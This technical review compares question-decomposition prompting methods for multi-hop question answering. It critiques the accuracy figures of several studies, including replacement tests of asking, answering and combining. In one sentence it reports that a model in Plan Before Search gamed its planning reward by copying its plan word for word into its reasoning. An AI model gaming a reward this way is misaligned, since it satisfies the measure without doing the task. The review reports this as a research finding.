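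### One shared text or separate calls

With self-ask, the original question is still in the model's context when it answers a follow-up question, which can matter when names are ambiguous. Suppose the original question is "When was the guitarist who recorded the theme of *The Deer Hunter* born?" The guitarist is John Williams, born in 1941. A separate handler that receives only "When was John Williams born?" will probably answer 1932, the birth year of the better-known film composer. The decomposer can prevent this by writing "the guitarist John Williams", but it has to predict that the name alone would be ambiguous.

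Least-to-most lies between self-ask and decomposed prompting, because each call includes the earlier sub-questions and answers. Khot and colleagues consider this a disadvantage because the model has to identify which earlier answers to use. In decomposed prompting, the controller inserts the relevant answer into the next sub-question.

Separate calls also keep each prompt short and leave more room for examples of each step. This mattered in 2022, when GPT-3 could read only about 2,000 tokens at once. Khot and colleagues had to make a smaller version of CommaQA so that four chain-of-thought examples would fit. Prompt length matters less for newer models, such as the Llama models that received about 10,000 tokens of retrieved text per question.

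A more lasting advantage is that developers can test and replace one handler without changing the others. If the handler for single-hop questions keeps getting birth years wrong, they can give it better examples or connect it to a database. With self-ask, changing the examples to improve one step may also affect how the model asks its other questions.

But separating the calls also makes a wrong sub-answer harder to notice. A handler that receives a question about Janet Waldo's government position cannot detect that the original question was about someone else. Such errors matter even more in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), where a model answers MuSiQue's sub-questions in order, with each answer filled into the next question, and the final answers become training data for the same model. Automatic filters check each answer's format and whether it occurs in the supplied passages or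 the question, but a wrong name can pass both checks. The training improved models of all three sizes, though the smallest, which had 2 billion parameters and the least reliable single-hop answers, gained least.

### The number of calls

For a chain question, the number of calls grows with the number of hops in two of the three methods.

| Method | Two hops | Four hops | n hops |
|---|---|---|---|
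| Self-ask without search | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Least-to-most in two stages | 3 | 5 | n + 1 |
| Decomposed prompting with one simple handler | 5 | 9 | 2n + 1 |

The open-domain version of decomposed prompting needs more calls. The Temple question takes at least seven model calls and two searches, because the decomposer also has to request the final reading. Each call resends its examples, which adds input tokens, and most calls can't start until the previous one finishes.

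*The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* considers only single-call methods because of cost. It argues that decomposed prompting in a single call would be much the same as self-ask, since the model would again write sub-questions and answers in one text. The advantage of the extra calls is that different steps can use different prompts, tools or models.

They also let a program intervene at more points. It can repeat a failed search, reject an answer in the wrong format, or ask the same sub-question twice and compare the results. When self-ask runs without a search engine, a program receives the sub-answers only after the model has finished, and correcting one means regenerating everything after it.

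Different steps can use models of different sizes, so the price need not rise in proportion to the number of calls. Khot and colleagues used a large model to decompose the questions and Flan-T5 models with 0.7 to 11 billion parameters to answer them. With decomposition and search, the largest Flan-T5 model scored about as well as systems that used only Codex.

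## How much decomposition still raises accuracy

In 2022, splitting questions into sub-questions helped even the strongest models. Patel, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?*, took 50 questions from each of eight test sets, including HotpotQA and DROP, and split them by hand. GPT-3's average score rose by about 24 percent, and RoBERTa's by about 29 percent with a calculator doing the arithmetic. When GPT-3 wrote the sub-questions itself, they were often incoherent or ended in the wrong calculation.

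Newer models differ much more than older ones in how much accuracy they gain from decomposition. The gain probably depends less on size than on whether the model reasons before it answers.

### Nine models answering from memory

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six multi-hop test sets, without providing any documents. One question asks which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Its sub-questions ask for the founding members, their capitals, and the northernmost of these capitals. Each model answered every question in three ways: directly, with all the gold sub-questions in one call (assistive), and with a separate call for each gold sub-question (incremental). The direct prompt asked for only the answer, on one line, and the assistive prompt included a few solved examples. In each incremental call,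 the model saw neither the original question nor the other sub-questions.

The table averages accuracy over the six test sets, counting each set equally. The last two columns give the change from direct answering in percentage points.

| Model | Direct | Assistive | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.8% | +10.1 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.9% | +9.9 | +7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | +10.7 | +14.1 |
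| Qwen3-32B | 24.3% | +11.9 | +9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.1% | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

All six open models gained accuracy, and the larger ones gained about as much as the smaller ones. The three frontier models gained almost nothing or lost accuracy. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1 answered 53.9 percent of questions correctly with the direct prompt. The assistive prompt raised that by 0.4 points, or one question out of 282, and the incremental prompt lowered it by 7.8 points, or 22 questions.

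The open models' gains also depended heavily on the test set. With the assistive prompt, they gained 24 points on average on Bamboogle, but only 6 on MuSiQue and 2 on HotpotQA. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, rose from 31.7 to 58.5 percent on Bamboogle and from 34.9 to 36.1 percent on HotpotQA. Missing facts may explain much of the difference, since a plan cannot help a model that lacks a fact needed to answer a sub-question. Some HotpotQA questions also don't require both hops, which leaves less for a plan to improve.

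A user would probably gain less than the table suggests, because the models received correct plans instead of writing their own. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote its own plans, the researchers judged 103 of 120 to be valid, and they note that weaker models often struggle to write good ones.

The gains are also measured against a prompt that asked only for the answer. The assistive prompt supplies a plan, but it also lets the model write down the bridge entity, as a chain of thought does. The models that Alazraki and colleagues tested had a negligible gap on Bamboogle when they used a chain of thought. An instruction to reason step by step might therefore have produced much of the 24-point gain without a plan.

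### Hidden reasoning in the direct answers

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* suggests that decomposition no longer helps frontier models because they have "internalized the necessary reasoning chains". But GPT-5.1 ran at medium reasoning effort, so it could work through the sub-questions in hidden text before giving its "direct" answer. The two Gemini models can also reason before they answer, and the paper doesn't report their reasoning settings. Across all nine models, direct answers averaged 199 output tokens, far more than one line needs, so at least some models were probably writing out reasoning.

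The difference between open and frontier models may therefore come largely from the frontier models reasoning before they answered, while the open models answered at once. If so, the frontier models may still be decomposing the questions in text that the user doesn't see. Their results are not evidence that they can combine the facts in a single forward pass.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, provide a better test because all their models reason before answering. They compared a single call with a sequence in which the model first writes a list of steps, separate calls carry them out, and a last call gives the final answer. Every step receives the original question, the plan and the earlier results. Both versions have the same total budget of thinking tokens, which are the tokens used for reasoning.

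The table shows accuracy with a budget of 10,000 thinking tokens. FRAMES is a set of multi-hop questions about world knowledge, and the MuSiQue questions all have four hops.

| Model | FRAMES, single call | FRAMES, planned steps | MuSiQue, single call | MuSiQue, planned steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.3% | 25.8% | 27.1% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 45.6% | 39.7% | 41.7% | 32.7% |
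| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.7% | 51.6% | 33.8% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 69.1% | 42.8% | 39.2% |

The DeepSeek model is the most informative because DeepSeek made it by training Llama 3.3 70B on examples of written reasoning. In the earlier study, the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B gained 14 points on FRAMES and 6.7 on MuSiQue when it answered sub-questions in separate calls. The reasoning version lost 5.9 points on FRAMES and 9 on MuSiQue with planned steps. Size cannot explain the difference, since it is the same for both models. The plans might explain it, because the reasoning model had to write its own while the ordinary one received correct ones.

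Planned steps helped the models when their thinking budget was very small. With a budget of 100 thinking tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65.4 percent of FRAMES questions correctly with planned steps and 36.8 percent in a single call. However, Gemini's limit is approximate, and its reported usage was unequal, at 281 thinking tokens for the planned steps and 84 for the single call. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single call was slightly more accurate, at 68 percent versus 67 percent.

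Tran and Kiela also tested Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the four-hop questions with no limit on thinking, and it scored about the same with a single call (49.1 percent) as with planned steps (48.9 percent). In robot control, *Embo-Harness* (2026) found that an extra call to split the task into subtasks added time and did not improve the performance of GPT-6-generation models.

Other prompts can still help a reasoning model a little. Tran and Kiela asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for ambiguities in the question and choose the likeliest interpretation before answering. Its accuracy on MuSiQue rose from 33.8 to 36.9 percent, while planning steps lowered it to 28.5. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that the words "think step-by-step" raised the score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of questions answered from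 memory.

### Better recall instead of decomposition

Reasoning before answering may improve a model's accuracy in ways other than splitting the question. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models on factual questions with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning helped even on a set where about 90 percent of the questions had a single hop and so left nothing to decompose. The gains were not clearly larger on questions labeled as needing several steps or reasoning.

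Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until the text was as long as the original. Accuracy was 26.2 percent with this filler and 20.6 percent with reasoning switched off, so some of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. Real reasoning helped more, partly because the model recalled related facts before answering.

GPT-5.1's high accuracy on direct questions is therefore weak evidence that it decomposes them internally, since reasoning may just help it remember more facts. But the set had only about a hundred complex questions, and Gekhman and colleagues caution that they did not compare simple and complex versions of the same question. Better recall also doesn't explain why gold sub-questions add so little. If GPT-5.1 remembered the facts but had trouble combining them, a correct plan should still have helped.

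### Missing facts and lost context

The frontier models had plenty of room to improve. GPT-5.1 got 46 percent of the MuSiQue questions wrong with the direct prompt, and a correct plan barely changed that. The most likely reason is that it didn't know or couldn't recall some of the facts.

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* supports this with the cases in which a model's direct and assistive answers disagreed. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro alike, both answers were wrong in about 67 percent of these cases. In the rest, the plan helped about as often as it hurt. It corrected GPT-5.1's answer in 15.3 percent of the disagreements and made a correct answer wrong in 17.6 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, both figures were 16.7 percent.

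When a model answers a question wrongly both directly and with the sub-questions, the paper classifies the case as a gap in knowledge. This is too simple, because some of these cases may reflect unclear questions. For example, one question asks for the area of the most populous city in Punjab. GPT-5.1 answered 159 square kilometres directly and 1,772 with the sub-questions, and the expected answer was 310. The model correctly identified the city as Lahore, but a city's area depends on where one draws its boundary.

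Missing facts and internal decomposition are compatible explanations. If a model already combines most of the facts it knows, its remaining errors will mostly involve facts it doesn't know, which a plan cannot supply.

Neither explanation accounts for the *losses* with the incremental prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 lost 3 to 4 points on average when they answered each sub-question in isolation, but lost nothing when they saw all the sub-questions together. Lost context is a plausible cause. With the incremental prompt, the model can't see the original question and must answer in one to three words where possible, which makes ambiguous names harder to resolve. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 3 points with both prompts, so something else must have contributed to its losses.

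A plan can also lead a model to a wrong answer when the model sees all the sub-questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked for the birth date of the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier*. When it answered directly, it correctly gave Larry Elmore's birth date. With the sub-questions, it first named the wrong artist, Keith Parkinson, and then gave Parkinson's birth date.

Tran and Kiela offer a general argument for keeping everything in one call. Let C be everything the model can read in a single call, M the messages that one step passes to the next, and Y the correct answer. Since the system produces M from C, the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than C does:

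I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. An ideal model given C will therefore be right at least as often as one given only M. But real models don't use all the information they have, as the compositionality gap shows, so arranging known facts to make them easier to use can raise accuracy without adding information.

To test when planned steps beat a single call, Tran and Kiela damaged the reasoning text of Qwen3-30B-A3B before it gave its answer. When they replaced 30 percent of the text with random tokens, the single call scored 24.3 percent on MuSiQue and planned steps scored 21.7 percent. When they replaced 70 percent, the single call scored 20 percent and planned steps scored 22.5 percent. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single call stayed ahead. Separate steps may therefore help a reasoning model whose reasoning has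 gone badly wrong, but such damage is much more severe than ordinary distraction.

For questions answered from memory, decomposition is worth trying with a model that otherwise answers immediately. It adds little accuracy with a reasoning model, and anyone who uses separate calls for other reasons should include the original question in each call.

### Questions answered with search

Systems that search for facts often have to split the question anyway, so the practical choice is between prompting a model to write the sub-queries and training it to do so.

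*Search-R1* (2025) takes the second approach. It teaches a model to call a search engine while reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. One method it compares against, Search-o1, relies on prompting instead. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Reasoning towards Multi-Step Multi-Source Search in Large Language Models* (2025) reports scores for both and for a model trained to reason but not to search.

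| Test | Prompted to search (Search-o1) | Trained to reason, no search | Trained to search (Search-R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 17.0 | 21.0 | 31.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.0 | 29.2 | 37.2 |
| MuSiQue | 8.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Bamboogle | 30.4 | 27.8 | 30.6 |

On three of the four tests, training a model to search gave much better results than prompting it to. Even the model that could not search did better on those three than the one that was only prompted to search. But Search-R1 was trained on questions based on Wikipedia, as these tests are, so it may have benefited from familiar material as well as from better queries.

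Explicit decomposition can still improve a model of this kind when training includes it. *Dep-Search* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to split questions into sub-questions, track which ones depend on others, and store its findings. The model scored 44.4 on HotpotQA and 45.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 32.8 and 33.2 for Search-R1. The stored findings may account for part of the gains of about 12 points. The Search-R1 scores are identical to those the 2025 paper lists for another version of the model, so *Dep-Search* may have reused published results instead of running both systems under the same conditions.

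*Plan Before Search* (2026) gives a more cautious estimate because it changed only one part of the training. Removing the reward for good planning lowered the average multi-hop scores of two 3-billion-parameter models by 1.7 and 2.5 points. The reward needed careful design, because in one version the model learned to earn it by copying its plan word for word into its reasoning, and its performance collapsed after about 90 training steps.

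*D²Plan* (2026) also credits its gains to learned planning. Other versions of its small model, trained on reasoning about the same questions but without a plan they could revise, did worse.

The quality of the sub-questions seems to matter less when a stronger model answers them. *SEARCH-R* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write sub-questions, then replaced it with untrained models prompted to do the same job. The score with the trained model was higher by 23.9 percent in relative terms when a small Llama model gave the answers, and by 4.7 percent when GPT-4o-mini did.

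Prompted decomposition remains useful in simpler systems that would otherwise search once with the whole question. In *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a language model split each question, the system searched for each part, and a second model ranked the passages. Together, these steps found more of the needed evidence and improved the answers without extra training. But splitting a question that was already precise could bring in irrelevant passages, so the paper suggests decomposing only questions that seem to need several hops.

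Most of the comparisons with trained models vary the training but not the prompt, so they don't show whether adding an instruction to decompose would help a model that already writes its own queries. Most of the models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters where the size is known. A frontier model that searches while it reasons may gain even less from such an instruction.

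## Which step fails: asking, answering or combining

To find out whether a model fails at asking sub-questions, answering them or combining the answers, an experimenter can do some of these steps for it. For example, if adding correct sub-answers to the prompt sharply raises accuracy, the model's wrong sub-answers were causing the errors that disappeared.

### The replacement test

The test runs the same questions three times and replaces one more of the model's steps each time. The accuracies in the table are invented.

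| Run | The experimenter supplies | The model still has to | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the question | Ask, answer and combine | 50% |
| 2 | Gold sub-questions | Answer and combine | 58% |
| 3 | Gold sub-questions and gold sub-answers | Combine | 85% |

Giving the model gold sub-questions raises accuracy by 8 points, which is the loss due to asking. Giving it gold sub-answers as well raises accuracy by another 27 points, which is the loss due to answering. The model still gets 15 percent of the questions wrong with both, and those errors come from combining the sub-answers.

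In the first run, the model has to write its own sub-questions. If it answered directly, the gain in the second run would include the benefit of writing down intermediate answers, which is unrelated to the quality of the sub-questions. The open models' gains in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* therefore don't measure how poorly those models write sub-questions.

Each gain is also a net figure, because the supplied material can turn some correct answers into wrong ones. With 100 questions, a gain of 8 points might mean that the gold sub-questions corrected 12 answers and made 4 others wrong. If the sub-questions had no real effect and each of the 16 changes was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 13. Detecting an effect of this size reliably takes several hundred questions.

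### Why the order of replacement matters

The share of failures attributed to each step depends on the order in which the experimenter replaces the steps, because a model can fail at two steps of the same question. Suppose a question asks for five events in order of date, and the model both misdates one event and sorts the dates incorrectly. Neither gold dates nor correct sorting alone would fix the answer, so this method attributes the failure entirely to the step replaced last. In the three runs above, that step is combining, so every question of this kind counts as a combining failure.

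To reverse the order, the experimenter can first pass the model's own dates to a program that sorts them correctly. Suppose that, of the 15 questions the model missed in the third run, it had asked and answered the sub-questions correctly by itself for 6, but got a date wrong in the other 9 even with gold sub-questions. The sorting program then fixes only the 6, which raises accuracy from 50 to 56 percent. Then adding gold sub-questions raises it to 64 percent, and adding gold dates raises it to 100.

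| Order of replacement | Asking | Answering | Combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-questions, sub-answers, combining | 8 | 27 | 15 |
| Combining, sub-questions, sub-answers | 8 | 36 | 6 |

Both orders are valid, so combining accounts for between 6 and 15 points in this example. An experimenter who does only the three usual runs gets 15.

Asking and answering are harder to test separately, because supplying gold sub-answers also reveals most of the sub-questions. For example, a prompt that states when the telephone was invented also indicates that this date matters.

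### What the gold answers have to settle

An error in the third run is a combining failure only if the gold sub-answers really determine the final answer. *Compositional Self-Improvement* writes this condition as

A(π, f\*(x₁), …, f\*(xₘ)) = f\*(x)

Here x is the whole problem, x₁ to xₘ are its parts, f\* gives the correct answer to each, π is the plan for splitting the problem, and A is the rule for combining the partial answers. The rule is valid if it turns correct partial answers into the correct answer to the whole problem.

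The paper gives an example in which correct partial answers combine into a wrong final answer. One can add 1133 and 2244 in blocks by computing 11 + 22 and 33 + 44 and writing the results side by side, which gives 3377. The same method turns 1160 + 2245 into 33105 instead of 3405. Both partial sums, 33 and 105, are correct, but the method does not carry the 1 from 105 into the first block.

Sub-questions in ordinary language can have the same flaw. If a question asks whether the Balfour Declaration or the October Revolution came first, and the sub-questions ask only for the years, both gold sub-answers are 1917. A model that then picks the wrong event has not failed at combining, because the years in the prompt do not show which event came first.

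Chain questions need a different third run because their last gold sub-answer is also the final answer, which for the Temple question is "chief of protocol". The third run can instead supply only the bridge entity, Shirley Temple. The gain then measures errors on the first hop, and most of the remaining errors come from the second.

People who have all the sub-answers rarely fail to combine them. In *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Su, Cardie and Healey (2025) had 40 crowd workers do each step separately, using the correct results of the earlier steps. The questions came from Ho and colleagues' test set, and the workers had paragraphs to read when a step required finding a fact.

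| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Splitting a question into sub-questions | 78.2% |
| Answering a single-hop sub-question | 84.1% |
| Combining the sub-answers | 97.3% |
| Answering the whole question | 80.2% |

The workers answered 80 percent of the whole questions correctly, which is higher than the product of their accuracies on the separate steps. A worker with an 84 percent chance of answering each of two sub-questions correctly would get both right about 71 percent of the time, if the two were independent. Each task had only about six questions, which may explain the mismatch.

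The score for splitting also understates how well models split questions. The most common mistake was leaving out the question that compares the sub-answers, especially when the comparison was obvious and a person would make it without being asked. The replacement test avoids this problem because it scores sub-questions by their effect on the final answer.

### Two-hop questions with the documents supplied

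Meng and colleagues ran a test close to the full replacement test. They gave models chain questions along with the two documents needed to answer each one. They translated the English questions and documents into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, so a model might have to find the bridge entity in an English document and the answer in an Arabic one. Their main model was the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google.

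Although the model did not have to recall any facts, it still got many sub-questions wrong. Composition failures made up at most 18 percent of its wrong answers in any language. In the rest, it had answered at least one sub-question wrongly, so reading errors were more common than failures to combine.

Tests that change the language of one document at a time suggest that the second hop is more fragile than the first. With everything in one language, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged an F1 score of 40.4, where F1 measures word overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The score was 39.9 when only the first document was in another language and 31.7 when only the second was. Part of the larger drop may come from translation, because the second document contains the answer and the model has to give it in the language of the question.

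Meng and colleagues then tried to repair the composition failures, meaning the wrong answers with both sub-questions right. Their prompt has three stages.

1. The model answers the first sub-question from the documents.
2. A program puts this answer into the second sub-question, and the model answers that.
3. The model receives the documents, the original question, both sub-questions and its own answers to them, and gives a final answer.

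On the composition failures, this raised the average F1 from 7.16 to 39.77. An instruction to think step by step helped less.

A score of 40 is oddly low. The model had answered both sub-questions correctly in all of these cases, so by the third stage the prompt should contain the right answer, and the model only has to repeat it. A program that returned the second sub-answer unchanged should have scored much higher. Supplying gold sub-answers made little difference on these cases, so mistakes in the model's own sub-answers don't explain the low score.

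The scoring method probably explains much of the shortfall. If the gold answer is "chief of protocol" and the model writes "chief of protocol of the United States", three of its six words match (scorers usually ignore "the"), and F1 is 67. A correct answer in the wrong language can score zero. Meng and colleagues list partial answers, translation problems and answers in the wrong language among the errors. Gemma also averaged only about 40 to 45 over all questions, without sub-questions, so a score near 40 is ordinary for this model and scorer.

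Meng and colleagues picked questions that the model had got wrong, so the starting score is close to zero, and some of these answers would have improved on any second attempt with a different prompt. The comparison with step-by-step thinking is better evidence for sub-questions, since both prompts gave the model the same second chance. The selection also lowers the final score, because the model may well repeat the wording of any answer that the scorer first rejected for its wording or language.

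An earlier version of the study, with 182 questions, reported a rise from about 10 to 67, so the gain depends heavily on the questions. Telling how many of the low scores are real errors would require human ratings. The experiment shows that explicit sub-questions help Gemma turn facts it has already found into an answer the scorer accepts, but it is weak evidence that the model cannot combine two facts.

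### Known dates in the wrong order

Questions that require combining facts depend more on the last step. Yu and colleagues tested models on 390 questions about the order of historical events, each requiring 2 to 11 dates. They counted failures only on questions that passed both of their tests of whether the model knew the facts.

The two-event questions ask which event came first. Longer questions require ranking a list of events, picking those that came after a given one, or finding the one that falls within an interval. The table shows how often two of the models failed and, in parentheses, the number of questions that counted.

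| Group | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 facts | 0% (17) | 12% (25) |
| 4 facts | 57% (44) | 70% (53) |
| 6 facts | 77% (22) | 79% (38) |
| 8 facts | 92–100% (11–13) | 81% (37) |

The top figure for Qwen3 is a range because the paper gives different values in different places. A third model, DeepHermes-3, recalled about as many single facts as these two but failed on 47 percent of the two-event questions and on all of the longest ones.

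Imprecise recall of dates is unlikely to explain the failures on two-event questions, because the two events were always more than 50 years apart. A model that can date each event only to the right half-century will usually still put them in the correct order.

But these percentages are based on 17 to 25 questions per model. In their appendices, Yu and colleagues report three more tests of short questions, two of them with many more questions per model. The contrast between the models is less consistent in these three tests.

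| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepHermes-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two events far apart (17–25 questions) | 0% | 12% | 47% |
| Short questions about widely known facts (360 questions) | 0% | 11% | 16% |
| Harder short questions | 3% | 50% | 40% |
| Science and history (88–100 questions) | 21% | 27% | 24% |

On the largest test, DeepHermes-3 failed on 16 percent of the questions instead of 47 percent. The three models are within 6 points of each other on the science and history questions. Yu and colleagues write that the models keep the same order there, but DeepHermes-3 does better than Qwen2.5 on the science and history questions and worse on the two-event questions. Qwen3's lead on short questions is the most consistent result.

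The steep rise with the number of facts has several possible causes besides difficulty in combining them. A ranking counts as wrong if a single event is out of place, so longer lists offer more chances to fail. Yu and colleagues also grouped questions of different lengths, putting seven-fact questions with four-fact ones, nine with six, and eleven with eight. Interval questions require two additional dates, those of the events that mark the start and end of the interval.

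The type of question can matter more than its length. In the four-fact group, Qwen3 failed on 13 of 14 ranking questions but only 5 of 13 questions about which events came after a given one.

Some apparent failures may come from flawed questions. One published example asks which of four events occurred between the end of the First World War and the moon landing. Only one option is supposed to be correct, but two fit: the discovery of penicillin in 1928 and the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. If many test questions have this flaw, some correct answers may be counted as failures to combine the dates.

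The automatic grader may also distort the comparison between models. In the hand-checked samples, it accepted 24 percent of the Qwen2.5 answers that a human accepted, compared with 72 percent for DeepHermes-3. Difficult cases are overrepresented in these samples, but the grader may still account for part of Qwen2.5's high failure rate on longer questions.

### The test with facts in the prompt

Yu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 with invented facts in the prompt, to show that recall was not the problem. They state a failure rate of 88.9 percent, but the rows of their results table imply 77.8 percent (28 of 36 questions).

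Even the lower figure conflicts with other numbers in the same table. On one type of spatial question, the model answered 97 percent of 33 questions correctly, or all but one, yet the table lists 11 failures among the 12 questions that passed the sub-question test. For a second spatial type, the reported accuracy implies at most two failures, but the table lists five. Correcting these two rows alone would leave at most 15 failures out of 36, or 42 percent.

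The sub-questions also look doubtful. The model answered 113 of the 165 full questions correctly, but got every sub-question right for only 36. A model can sometimes answer a full question without being able to answer each part, but a difference this large suggests a problem with the sub-questions or their scoring. The experiment's figures are too inconsistent to support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the bottleneck is assembling facts rather than looking them up.

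### Longer reasoning

The main test allowed the models one to four sentences of reasoning, which is more than direct answering allows but very little for listing and sorting eight dates. Yu and colleagues therefore let Qwen3 reason for up to 16,000 tokens. It corrected 13 of 18 failures in the four-fact group, 7 of 10 in the six-fact group and 3 of 4 in the eight-fact group. In total, it corrected 23 of 32, or 72 percent, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

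With longer reasoning, Qwen3's failure rate also stopped rising with the number of facts. It was 29 percent for four facts, 19 percent for six and 23 percent for eight. Qwen2.5 improved less when Yu and colleagues told it to think step by step. Its failure rate fell from 70 to 39 percent for four facts and from 79 to 69 percent for six. For eight facts it fell from 81 to 56 percent, but the 56 percent figure is based on only nine questions.

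Both models answered single-fact questions less consistently in this mode, so fewer questions qualified, and the rates before and after cover slightly different sets of questions. The 23 corrected failures are better evidence because Qwen3 answered the same questions both times.

Longer reasoning cut Qwen3's failure rate on ranking questions to 4 percent, but the model still failed on 53 percent of the questions about which events came after a given one. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that some structures remain difficult even with long reasoning. Ambiguous questions could also explain the difference, because several events may come after a given one, and a grader that expects only one of them will reject correct answers. Rankings avoid this problem because a list of dated events has one right order.

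The recovery shows that most of Qwen3's failures came from having too little room to reason. It doesn't show whether the extra reasoning helped with combining or answering, because a model that reasons for longer can also recall each date more carefully. Supplying the correct dates with the full question would distinguish the two, but Yu and colleagues supplied facts only in the experiment that used invented facts.

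### Rewarding answers and imitating reasoning

Training can also reduce the failures. Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen2.5 for correct answers, and trained other copies of it to imitate either the gold answer alone or a written chain of reasoning followed by the answer. The table shows the failure rates after training.

| Training | 2 facts | 4 facts | 6 facts | 8 facts |
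|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| Rewards, on 2 and 4 facts | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| Rewards, on 2, 4 and 6 facts, with a larger budget | 0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| Rewards, on all four lengths, with a larger budget | 0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |
| Imitating answers, on 2 and 4 facts | 19.0% | 63.8% | – | – |
| Imitating reasoning, on 2 and 4 facts | 23.5% | 76.9% | – | – |

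Rewards worked much better than imitation with the same base model, questions and training budget. Yu and colleagues add that imitating reasoning damages composition, but with about 50 questions, the rise from 69.8 to 76.9 percent is too small to establish that. The results support the weaker conclusion that imitation didn't help.

The large drops at trained lengths may partly reflect questions that the model had already seen. The training sets contained 120, 210 and 300 questions. Excluding questions with seven, nine and eleven facts, the test has exactly 120 questions with two or four facts, 210 with two to six, and 300 with two to eight. Yu and colleagues do not describe a separate set of training questions.

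Results on question lengths that the model did not train on are safer evidence. After training on two-fact and four-fact questions, its failure rate fell by 19 points on six-fact questions and by 7 points on eight-fact ones, though the 7-point drop could be due to chance. For the trained lengths, the copy that learned to imitate gold answers to the same short questions still failed on 64 percent of the four-fact ones, which provides some reassurance that this amount of training did not simply let a model memorize the test.

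### Combining answers or combining passages

At the last step, a system that searches for documents can either combine the sub-answers or ignore them and answer the original question from the passages it has found. In *Mitigating Lost-in-Retrieval Problems in Retrieval Augmented Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on 200 questions from each of three test sets.

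In sub-answer integration, the model receives only the sub-questions and their answers. This keeps the text short, but one wrong sub-answer can make the final answer wrong. In sub-context integration, a program collects the sentences from all the searches, removes duplicates and ranks them by relevance, and the model answers from those sentences. The model can then recover from a wrong sub-answer if the right sentence is among them, but it has to read more irrelevant text. The table gives F1 scores, with sub-answer integration first.

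| Model | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5 / 47.9 | 62.6 / 56.5 | 60.7 / 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.8 / 49.4 | 64.2 / 65.9 | 60.6 / 64.5 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 51.7 / 49.4 | 67.4 / 70.6 | 55.4 / 64.2 |

All three models did better with passages than with sub-answers on HotpotQA. On the other two datasets, each method scored higher in three of the six comparisons, mostly by margins that could easily be due to chance with 200 questions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini reasons well from short answers while the other two models handle long texts better, but they did not test this separately.

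The comparison cannot isolate the combining step, because sub-answers and passages give the model different information. If the model does better with passages, that may be because some sub-answers were wrong. Repeating the comparison with gold sub-answers would test this. A system could also give the model both the sub-answers and the passages, as Meng and colleagues' three-stage prompt does with its documents.

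Zhu and colleagues also found an error in asking that looks like an error in answering. Their systems often wrote second sub-questions such as "What was the home city of this author?", which a search engine cannot use because the author isn't named. One system correctly found that John Phan was born in Da Nang, then asked which region "this place" was in. The search returned a text about a phone company founded in Ho Chi Minh City, and the system gave that city as its answer.

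A rewriting step fixed many of these cases by putting the previous answer into the next sub-question. On MuSiQue, the share of needed text among the top two search results was 56 percent for first sub-questions and 41 percent for second ones. Rewriting the second sub-questions raised their share to 59 percent.

Removing the rewriting step works like a small replacement test for asking. With sub-answer integration and GPT-4o-mini, removing it lowered F1 by 12 points on MuSiQue but by only 3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where many questions split into two independent lookups. In a test that supplied only gold sub-answers, the 12-point loss would have looked like a failure of answering.

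### Chain questions

When models answer chain questions in steps, missing facts explain their failures better than poor combining does. The last sub-answer is already the final answer, so nothing is left to combine, and the low scores in the study by Meng and colleagues are probably due in large part to the form of the answers. Frontier models also gain almost nothing from being given gold sub-questions, which suggests that they rarely fail at asking when they answer from memory.

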